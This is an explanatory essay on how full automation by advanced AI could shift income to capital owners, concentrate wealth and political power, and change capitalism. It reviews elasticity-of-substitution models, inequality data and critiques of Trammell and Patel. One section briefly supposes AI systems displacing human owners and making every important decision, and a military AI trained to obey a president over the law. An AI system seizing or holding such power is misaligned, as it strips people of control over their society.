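# Advanced AI, the concentration of economic and political power, and the future of capitalism

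## What is being claimed about AI, ownership and capitalism?

Most people earn a living by working. Economists, philosophers and AI policy researchers have begun to ask what would happen to income and power if machines could do that work instead. They consider two scenarios, neither of which describes today's economy. In the first, advanced AI can do most of the tasks that people now do for pay, at a competitive cost. In the second, full automation, machines can do all physical and mental work, and production no longer needs human labour.

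The much-discussed essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, argues that after full automation nearly everything will end up with the people who were richest when the change came, or with their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily and across borders. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) separately examines the essay's claims that labour's share of income goes to zero and that a global tax on capital is then more or less the only remedy for extreme inequality.

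The wider debate contains at least four claims about what AI will do, and people slide easily from one to the next:

1. Income shifts from workers to owners.
2. Ownership narrows to a few people, firms or states.
3. Economic control becomes political control.
4. AI displaces human owners as well as workers, or brings capitalism to an end.

Each needs different things to be true, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

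### Capital, labour and the Gini coefficient

Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as a barber shop's chair, scissors and building, or an AI company's chips, software and the land under its data centre. Labour is the work people do, such as cutting hair. If a barber shop has $100,000 left after paying its suppliers for the year, and $65,000 of that goes to the barbers, its labour share is 65%. The other 35%, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent, is its capital share. Statisticians calculate these shares for whole countries too, and Trammell and Patel estimate that the capital share in the developed world has historically been between 20% and 40%.

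Income is what a person receives over a period, and wealth is what they own at one moment, minus debts. A barber who earns $50,000 a year and has no savings has an income but no wealth, while the landlord who owns the barbershop has wealth even in a year when it stands empty and brings in no rent.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It equals the average gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average amount per person. If half a town has nothing and the other half shares everything equally, the town's Gini is 0.5. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. Incomes would therefore be far more unequal if Americans were paid only for what they own, instead of mostly for their work.

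### More income for owners, or fewer owners

For income to shift from workers to owners, machines have to replace workers and not just equip them. A hammer is worth little without someone to swing it, so accumulating tools has tended to make workers more valuable. The outcome depends on how readily producers swap capital for labour when the relative price changes, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If machines remain unable to do some necessary job, labour's share of income could even rise. The income at stake is what the world spends on human labour, which *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts at roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world output.

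None of this requires ownership to become more concentrated. If every citizen held an equal stake in a fund that owned all the machines, wages could vanish and the capital share could reach 100%, and incomes would still be equal.

Ownership can become more concentrated if large owners save more than small ones or earn better returns. A few firms might also build a lead that rivals cannot close. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described how this could happen in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. He argued that firms with more data and computing power have an advantage in AI, and that AI speeds up the development of more AI, so a small number of firms could come to dominate and their owners could collect most of the returns. He also described how competition could instead make AI a cheap commodity that any small business can use, but he did not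 predict either outcome.

Concentrated ownership can have almost no effect on the distribution of income. Trammell and Patel give the example of carrots. Two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's supply, but this adds very little to inequality because carrots account for a tiny share of national income.

A calculation with invented round numbers shows how the two changes interact. Suppose the richest tenth own 75% of all capital and earn 30% of all wages. If *c* is the share of total income that goes to capital, the richest tenth receive 0.75*c* + 0.30(1 − *c*) of total income. The table gives their share of income for two values of *c*, first if they own 75% of capital and then if they own 95%.

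| Capital owned by the richest tenth | Their income when the capital share is 30% | Their income when the capital share is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43.5% of the total | 75% of the total |
| 95% | 49.5% of the total | 95% of the total |

While wages still make up most of national income, drastically concentrating ownership raises the richest tenth's share of income by only six percentage points. Raising the capital share to 100% adds more than thirty points, even if nobody's holdings change. Trammell and Patel use real data to make the same point, calculating that full automation would raise the US income Gini from 0.42 to around 0.75 if all kinds of capital became equally productive and ownership stayed as it is.

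It also matters who the owners are. One firm could supply most of the world's AI while millions of people held its shares through their pensions. The profits would then spread widely, but a handful of executives would still decide what the AI did. A state that owned every data centre could pay the proceeds to its citizens or keep them.

### From money to power

Power is harder to define than income. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber. They define power as "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours", including when others resist. On this definition, power is concentrated when a few people can get the outcomes they want even if almost everyone else resists.

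Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme form. AI has to enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. That actor or group has to use the power to severely disempower the majority. And the new order has to reinforce itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly that a court can still break up does not meet the last condition, however rich its owners. 80,000 Hours uses a definition that is stricter in another respect, because it requires a small number of people to make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough by itself, because no single government makes all those decisions now.

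Rich people already influence politics, but they depend on many other people to get anything done. It takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon. Rulers likewise need soldiers who obey, officials who turn up and workers who pay tax. For economic control to become political control, AI has to weaken that dependence. 80,000 Hours describes a government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies and so loses a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. Courts, elections and regulators would also have to fail to respond, and they might not. 80,000 Hours concedes that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today, and that the ordinary regulatory response may be enough to prevent it.

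Trammell and Patel accept the income shift but still think democracy could survive it. They are responding to the argument that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could organise, and that it will fade once those workers have no valuable labour to withhold. They reply that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that the means of destruction may stay widely spread after labour has lost its value. They say it should be possible "with some imagination" to build a system on that basis, but they do not explain how the ability to destroy would give people a say over their society's laws.

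Political control can also become concentrated without any economic change beforehand. If engineers train a country's military AI to obey the president instead of the law, the president could use it to stage a coup. This could happen even if the president owned no AI companies and wages still made up most of national income.

### Owners that are not human

Predictions about dynasties of AI billionaires assume that the owners will still be people. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they keep making sensible investment decisions in a world beyond their understanding, and that everybody respects private property indefinitely, at any scale. If any of these fails, the billionaires' heirs may lose out along with everyone else.

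AI systems could displace human owners in more than one way. They might earn and hold assets themselves, which would require laws or customs that let them keep what they earn. Or people might keep the legal title while AI systems made every important decision. 80,000 Hours treats power held by AI systems as a separate problem from power held by a few humans, but acknowledges that the two can't be cleanly separated and that many scenarios involve some of both. If AI systems become the owners in the long run, however, human ownership will have ended rather than narrowed permanently to a few families, so anyone who predicts both outcomes has to say which comes first.

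Whether capitalism would end is a different matter, and the answer hangs on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) opens by suggesting that no concept is more contested. Four features recur in the standard accounts and make a workable definition:

- private ownership of productive assets: individuals and companies own most factories, machines and land;
- wage labour: most people live by selling their work to an employer;
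- market allocation: prices and trade, more than planners, settle what gets made and who gets it;
- reinvestment for profit: owners put their gains back into production in order to make more.

Each feature is much older than capitalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so capitalism has to be defined by their combination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise requires every feature on its list. Philosophers disagree about which features are essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* counts private ownership, markets and people's legal ownership of their own labour power as essential, but production for profit as only typical.

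Full automation would remove wage labour but could leave the other three features in place. Karl Marx held that capitalism cannot exist without widespread wage labour, so on that view a fully automated economy would not be capitalist, even if it still had a stock exchange. The tradition of Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman treats private property and free markets as the basis of capitalism, and both could survive full automation.

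Capitalism could also end with people in charge. A government that took over the data centres and robot factories would abolish most private ownership of productive assets without any AI system owning anything. By the definition in the *Socialism* entry, the result would be socialism only if the people engaged in economic life controlled that government democratically; otherwise it would be statism. An economy of AI-owned companies that traded and reinvested for profit would keep more of capitalism's four features than socialism or statism would.

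### The starting point

Any change would begin from a world that is already very unequal. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, the richest tenth of adults receive 53% of the world's income and own three-quarters of its wealth, while the poorest half receive 8% and own 2%. The top 1% own 37% of the wealth. The Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that fewer than 60,000 people together own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity. The richest tenth's share of income has barely changed in two centuries, rising from 50% in 1820 to 52% in 1980, and since 1980 incomes have grown faster in the poorest half than in the top tenth. But billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year over the past three decades, compared with 3.4% for the poorest half.

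Political rights are scarce too. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on ratings by thousands of country experts, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the government. The United States lost its liberal democracy rating in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, although its scores for elections held steady. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall, so its size depends heavily on how experts classify India.

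Economic power is much more dispersed between companies than one might think from the wealth figures. No company has revenue equal to even 1% of world output. Amazon, which ranks first in Fortune (2026), had revenue of just over $700 billion in 2025, about 0.6% of the $118.2 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives for world output that year. Even that overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, while world output counts only the value each business adds. Alphabet, the most profitable company, made a profit of $132 billion, roughly 0.1% of world output. By comparison, the IMF puts China at 19.6% of the world economy and the United States at 14.6%, after adjusting for differences in prices.

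Large fortunes and strong political rights coexist today. According to the World Inequality Lab, the average person in the richest tenth of Europeans owns nearly 200 times as much as the average person in the poorest half, yet Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the world's three highest scores for liberal democracy. But all three governments still depend on people who work and pay tax.

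## Why would income shift from workers to owners?

To work out how income divides between owners and workers, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The usual choice for this question is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital, a number between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

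In a competitive market, firms keep renting machines until the last machine adds only as much output as it costs to rent. The rent on each unit of capital then equals the extra output from one more unit, which works out at aK^(ρ − 1)Y^(1 − ρ). Multiplying that by K gives the owners' total income, and dividing by Y gives their share:

Capital share = aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

If ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks as K grows, so building more machines lowers the capital share, and economists call capital and labour gross complements. If ρ is positive, building more machines raises the capital share, and economists call capital and labour gross substitutes.

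Suppose a is 1/3 and K and L are both 1. Output is 1, and owners receive a third of it whatever the value of σ. Now suppose capital grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same.

| σ | Output | Capital share | Change in the wage | Change in rent per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | +104% | −98% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | +115% | −78% |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | +72% | −46% |
| Infinite | 4.00 | 83% | 0% | 0% |

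At σ = 0.5, owners have ten times as many machines but earn about a fifth of what they earned before, because each machine is nearly useless without someone to run it. At σ = 2, their income rises more than fivefold. Pay can still rise rapidly while labour's share falls. In this case, workers' share drops from 67% to 39%, but the wage rises by 72% because total output grows to 2.96 times its original level. If capital grows a hundredfold instead, the capital share reaches 83% and the wage quadruples.

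In the last row, σ is infinite, so capital and labour are perfect substitutes and the formula becomes addition: Y = aK + (1 − a)L. Extra machines add to output without making anyone's work more valuable, so the wage doesn't change.

### When a machine can do the whole job

Once a machine can do everything a worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than the machine would cost. Suppose a robot can cut hair for $12 an hour, including its rent and electricity. Unless customers prefer a human, barbers can charge at most $12 an hour, even if the town becomes ten times richer. Without robots, a richer town with the same number of barbers would bid up the price of a haircut, but with robots available, it adds more of them instead.

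*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. In this economy, a worker's wage cannot exceed the value of the compute needed to do the same work. That value is above zero, because compute used to do an accountant's work can't be used for anything else, but it doesn't keep growing with the economy. As compute multiplies and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

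Total wages would still be at least as high as before, according to Restrepo. If a small group of workers walled themselves off from AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. In a competitive economy, people end up where they add most to output, so workers in the AI economy must be adding at least that much. This proof covers only total wages, and people with a scarce skill can lose heavily when computers master the last of their tasks. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the walled-off workers need land, they have to bid for it against the AI economy, and wages could fall below their old level.

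*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI and workers share a common stock of ordinary physical capital. In this model, more AI lowers the labour share whenever σ between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above about 3.03. Between those values, workers earn more in absolute terms but fall behind owners.

### Piketty's thesis and its critics

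The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a major war intervenes. His argument is partly about which owners save most and earn the best returns, and partly that the capital share tends to rise as capital accumulates, which requires σ to be above 1 in the formula above. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right under full automation.

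On one view, capital is like water in a desert. A small group that owns all the oases can charge a lot for water. If the owners all keep digging until water is plentiful, they will have far more to sell but earn less in total, and everyone else will drink cheaply. Similarly, on this view, capital accumulation has tended to correct the inequality it causes.

Most of the statistical evidence supports them. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the borderline, but they attribute the high figure to publication bias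 and two choices of method. Correcting for these lowers the average to 0.3.

Both reviews' estimates of σ are below 1, but the gap between 0.3 and 0.87 matters. In the worked example, multiplying capital by ten would cut the capital share from 33% to 26% at σ = 0.87, and to almost nothing at σ = 0.3. The capital share hasn't collapsed even though capital has grown enormously, because technology has also made each worker more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

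Trammell and Patel add some indirect evidence that capital cannot yet replace labour. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that firms are short of it. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already replace labour, each advance in technology should have raised the growth rate permanently.

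Their argument from the stability of the capital share is weaker. They say that a roughly constant share would be a coincidence if capital and labour were substitutes, but natural if production needs both, just as people spend similar amounts on left and right shoes. The share can also hold steady because two large forces happen to offset each other. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu in which automation raises the capital share by giving machines more tasks, while better machines lower it by making those tasks cheap. Faster automation could upset that balance.

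Piketty's own evidence comes from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century than they had before or have now. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the wars left a backlog of useful machines to rebuild, so returns could hold up for a while. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions when he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and changing prices.

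These findings all come from machines that needed people to design, run and repair them. They are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but they can't show what σ will be when machines no longer need people.

### Growth, wages and income shares after automation

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) is the most complete survey of what would follow. It also gives an argument for why σ would eventually change. Suppose the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed share of income. Then wages grow without limit. If people know how to build a machine that can do all human work, and its cost stays fixed, the machine must eventually become cheaper than the worker. Full automation would then arrive even if the machine never improved. The conclusion depends on growth continuing and on such a machine being possible.

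Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last, so growth today relies on making workers more productive, which rich countries have done at about 2% a year. Once capital is a gross substitute for labour, accumulating machines can sustain growth by itself. In the simplest case, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, and B is what a worker produces. Output then grows exponentially even if A never changes, and the labour share, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero. If A rises too, the growth rate keeps rising and the labour share falls faster.

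Land and other natural resources can slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which resources always receive 5% of income. Growth no longer accelerates forever, but automation still raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold and lifts the capital share from 33% to 95%. Their results for automated production, on the assumption that new technology mainly improves machines, are as follows:

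| Inputs | How well machines replace workers | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | Closely | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Capital and labour | Perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Capital, labour and fixed resources | Closely | Faster than today | Falls to zero | Could rise or fall |
| Capital, labour and fixed resources | Perfectly | Faster than today | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

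The labour share falls in every row, while the effect on wages varies widely. Trammell and Korinek treat one exception to the falling share as an edge case. If machines can build more machines unaided but σ is exactly 1 in the production of consumer goods, growth takes off and labour's share of consumer spending stays constant.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. Suppose robots make goods without people in one sector, and people work with equipment in another. When robots improve, investors put money into robots instead of equipment, so workers have less equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

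Automating research alone would have less certain effects. If production still needed people, labour would probably keep a positive share of income. Growth might speed up only modestly, because ideas get harder to find. On one estimate that Trammell and Korinek use, automating research would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But they also discuss the semiconductor industry, where research has been so productive that the same model could produce explosive growth.

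### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

Albrecht accepts that AI could push σ above 1 and raise the capital share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but disputes that it follows that the share would reach 100%. Albrecht argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines and people are perfect substitutes across the whole economy, or if σ is above 1 and capital keeps accumulating forever. Savers add capital only while its return covers depreciation plus the reward they demand for waiting. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops and labour keeps some of the income.

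In the example with σ = 2, the eventual capital share depends heavily on the hurdle. If a unit of capital takes one unit of output to build, its yearly return falls as capital accumulates but never drops below 11%. With a hurdle of 10%, people never stop building, and the capital share approaches 100%. With a hurdle of 15%, they stop once there is about 33 times as much capital as at the start, and the capital share settles at 74%.

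Albrecht thinks the hurdle could be much higher for AI because fast progress quickly makes machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a study in which graphics processors, the chips behind most AI, lost 30% of their value each year. Adding 3% for savers' impatience gives a hurdle of 33%, and the return on capital has to stay above that however much capital accumulates.

This is a sound objection to anyone who infers a zero labour share from σ being above 1, but it is less convincing if technology keeps improving. Obsolescence at a steady pace adds a fixed amount to the hurdle, while the improvements that cause it compound, so the return on new machines would eventually exceed the hurdle. Scarce land may not protect workers' share either, though Albrecht suggests it might. In Trammell and Korinek's model with fixed resources, continuing progress still drives the labour share to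 zero, and landowners keep their 5%.

Albrecht also goes too far in saying that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. If output is Y = AK + BL, a worker still adds B however many machines there are. The labour share falls because capital income grows while the wage stays the same, so this case also requires capital to accumulate. Trammell and Patel partly assume this, since a note they added in January 2026 includes abundant capital in their definition of full automation.

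### Bottlenecks

A different reply is that some necessary work will always need people. If so, automating everything else would make that work more valuable, and labour's share of income could rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while humans still have to decide which matrix to invert.

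Jones and Tonetti model the economy as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, so plenty of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. Within each task, a machine can completely replace a person. If AI performed a third of the economy's work, by value, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds would limit it. Infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6.

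In the long run, their model can go three ways:

- If machines eventually take over every task, the capital share goes to 100% and growth explodes.
- If people must always do 3% of tasks, the capital share falls to zero, because the automated tasks become so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the human ones.
- If the human tasks dwindle towards nothing but never quite disappear, the capital share stays near 36%, about where it is now.

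To calibrate the model to US history, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT queries to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". The estimates affect how quickly the three paths separate, but the assumptions about the last few tasks determine where each path ends.

Restrepo would answer that human bottlenecks can't last if computers can do every task at some price. As the economy grows, scarce human work gets more expensive until automating it is profitable. People may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in the arts and hospitality, but their wages still can't exceed the cost of having a machine do the work. Restrepo expects that even in therapy, enough compute would make up for the missing human touch.

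It is harder to see how machines could replace work that people value because a human does it. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but it can't provide a human performance. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is now machine-made goods and L is human services. The maximum satisfaction from machine goods is ten times the maximum from human services. Yet if L stays at 1, the share of spending on machine goods falls from 91% when K is 1 to 48% when K is 5 and about 1% when K is 10, because the consumer then has so many machine goods that another one adds almost no satisfaction.

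Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because machines will keep creating new products that people want. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept launching new drinks, even though its maker could always control its supply. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of more horses and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers, but new goods gave people other things to buy. Human services also take time to enjoy, so if machine-made entertainment becomes far better than a concert, some people will skip the concert even when it is free.

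The evidence is limited and mixed. Trammell cites work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. But the overall labour share fell as the country grew richer, because new uses for capital outweighed that preference. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of US output, so human performance would have to expand enormously to support the labour share. Much of the added pay might also go to a few stars, which would raise the labour share more than it would benefit the typical worker.

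### The assumption that decides it

The dispute is over whether people, as they grow richer, will keep spending a substantial part of their income on things for which they accept no machine-made substitute. If so, labour can keep a large share of income however capable machines become. Otherwise, σ ends up above 1 and labour's share falls for as long as capital grows faster than the workforce. Neither the historical estimates nor a list of jobs that AI does badly today can settle this, since a single important, lasting bottleneck would be enough to keep labour's share large.

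Current growth figures may not help either. If AI continues historical patterns, growth is indistinguishable across Jones and Tonetti's three futures for the next 75 years. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, the futures diverge much sooner, and with full automation, incomes in their model become infinite before 2060.

Even with the right software, machines would take time to outnumber people. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI were as efficient as a human brain, compared with a world population of more than 8 billion. They also estimate that this computing stock doubles about every ten months. At that pace, it could run as many virtual researchers as there are people today in roughly eight years, but physical work would also require robots.

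## Would ownership keep narrowing once machines do the work?

If wages shrink to a small part of income, people have to live on what they own. Trammell and Patel predict that ownership would then become increasingly concentrated, because some fortunes would grow faster than others and nothing would correct the gap. They say that at present, as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which corrects the gap.

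### Who owns what now

Trammell and Patel's Gini coefficient of 0.75 for US wealth may be too low. They first gave 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, and lowered it after the report went offline because Trammell suspected a mistake. But *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States* (Kuhn and Ríos-Rull, 2025) also gives 0.83, using the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, which deliberately oversamples wealthy households. UBS's latest report puts the coefficient at 0.77, according to Fortune (2026), with average wealth of $696,277 per adult and a median of $68,998.

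Definitions may explain some of the spread. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull leave out Social Security and traditional company pensions, and including them would probably make wealth look more equal. The survey also omits the 400 richest Americans, which makes wealth look more equal than it is. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull's Gini for income is 0.61, against Trammell and Patel's 0.42, so on their figures inequality would start higher and rise less if people came to live off capital alone.

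For shares, Trammell and Patel rely on a breakdown for 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) gives the middle groups about twice as much as that breakdown does. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% held $28.3 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026) and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*, 2026). Those amounts imply the top two percentages in the right-hand column.

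| Americans ranked by wealth | Public shares in 2023, Trammell and Patel | Shares and mutual funds in late 2025, Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 12% |
| Poorest half | 1% | 1% |

If everyone within a group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90 on the older figures and 0.87 on the newer ones. Holdings vary widely within each group, so the true coefficient is higher. Inequality within the richest 1% can add only about 0.005 because the group is so small. Differences within the next 9% and the next 40% matter more, and could plausibly push the total somewhat above 0.9. That is lower than Trammell and Patel's estimate of probably well over 0.9, which they base on how much holdings vary among the richest 1%.

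Whether ownership is already narrowing depends on the asset and the period. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull find that the top 1%'s share of wealth rose from 30% in 1989 to 39% in 2016, then fell to 35% in 2022 as rising house prices increased middle-class wealth. The Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts, which combine survey data with national balance sheets, put the share at 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025. CBS News reported that this was the highest since the series began in 1989. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains.

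Rising stock prices can concentrate wealth among shareholders even if nobody buys or sells a share. According to the Federal Reserve, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 21.2% of shares and mutual funds in 2002 and 11.6% in late 2017, and they still held 11.6% in early 2026. The AI boom has made shareholders richer, but it hasn't reduced this group's portion of stock holdings further.

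### Houses, shares and AI companies

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, mostly through homes they own or partly own. A house provides shelter, but it isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity, so it earns nothing extra when those industries boom. Most of its price comes from the building, which wears out, or from being close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. Land alone is often cheap. The price of the median US house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

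House and share prices can move in opposite directions. In the last quarter of 2025, Americans' shares gained $1.6 trillion while their real estate lost roughly $400 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Wall Street Rally Overpowers Housing Slump to Lift Household Wealth*. Still, Trammell and Patel may be too pessimistic about some homes. thezvi reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thinks people would spend more on good residential locations, among other things. That would help owners in sought-after cities more than owners in Kansas City.

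Shares give better exposure, but 42% of Americans had none in 2022. Only 19% of families owned individual shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). A 10% return on $30,000 would be $3,000 a year, too little to replace a wage.

Founders, employees and large investors own most of the AI start-ups, so Trammell and Patel expect the most productive capital to be the most concentrated. However, they note in a footnote that the developers of a new technology usually collect only a minority of the profits it creates. Railway companies, for example, gained less from railways than the businesses that could now ship goods cheaply.

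In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) build a similar ranking into their model by assuming that skills are spread most evenly across the population, physical capital less evenly and AI least evenly. They reason that everyone has one brain, whereas training a frontier model costs so much that a few companies dominate. But they take their Gini figures from Trammell and Patel, so their model is not independent evidence about ownership.

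They also assume that inequality within each of the three categories stays constant unless governments intervene. Inequality rises in their model even though ownership doesn't narrow further, because income moves from skills to assets that fewer people own. In the long run, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of compute and robots, the scarce equipment that AI software needs, so owning chips would matter more than owning models.

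### How small differences compound

If, after full automation, everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, every fortune would grow at the same pace and ownership would stop narrowing. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

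Inequality can keep growing only if some owners save more or earn more than others, year after year. For example, if two families each start with $1 million and reinvest everything, the gap between them will grow every year if one earns 10% a year and the other earns 12%.

| Years | Fortune growing at 10% | Fortune growing at 12% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.6 million | $3.1 million | 1.2 |
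| 50 | $117 million | $289 million | 2.5 |
| 100 | $13.8 billion | $83.5 billion | 6.1 |

Differences in saving have the same effect. If both families earn 12% but one spends a sixth of its gains, that family's fortune grows at 10%. Rich people have historically saved a larger fraction of their income than poor people. Trammell and Patel argue that the reason hardly matters, because people who persistently save more will end up among the richest, whether or not they started rich.

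At these rates, ownership would narrow slowly. If the two families owned everything between them, the one whose wealth grew faster would have 71% after 50 years and would need about 255 years to reach 99%. Few saving habits, tax systems or families stay the same for that long. But Trammell and Patel expect much higher returns under full automation. If both families earned 60% a year and one still spent a sixth of its gains, the other would own 99% in about 71 years.

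### Whether large investors would keep earning more

Good investment advice costs money, and a large fund can spread the cost over more capital. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Patel put more weight on young companies that grow very fast while still private, when only founders, early employees and private investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

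They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets, such as unpublished technology. An outsider can count a factory's machines but can't easily judge what a secret algorithm is worth, and publishing the details might destroy its value. Large investors can pay experts to investigate, so they will often offer more for the company than the public would. Extreme inequality would give companies even less reason to list their shares, because ordinary savers would have little money to invest.

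The evidence on returns is less favourable to this argument. Bricker, Moore and Volz (2025) find that public firms have generally earned higher returns than private ones over the past 30 years, except in the run-up to the global financial crisis. Their estimate covers private firms in general, so large investors may still do better in the fastest-growing start-ups. But the increase from 8% to 19% isn't enough to show that the rich earn higher returns.

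Small investors also get some indirect access, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. AI could widen that access by making secretive companies easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept this and expect AI advisers to make individual investing talent irrelevant, but they doubt the gap in returns would disappear entirely.

### Inheritance and the forces that break up fortunes

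A person who inherits nothing can now save from wages and retire with a house and some shares. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents have, how much they pass on and how many children share it. Longer lives would delay inheritances. *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over are already the wealthiest in America, and that the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025. Those three years included large stock market gains, however, so they are weak evidence about a world without wages.

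New entrants have often overtaken old fortunes. A founder who starts with an idea can become richer than the heirs who finance the company. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves AI systems that somebody owns, because the gains from new companies would go to existing owners. (If AI systems could own property, they might be the new entrants.)

Heirs can also squander what they inherit. In an automated economy they could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts more often to stop descendants from spending the capital. AI might make such restrictions easier to enforce.

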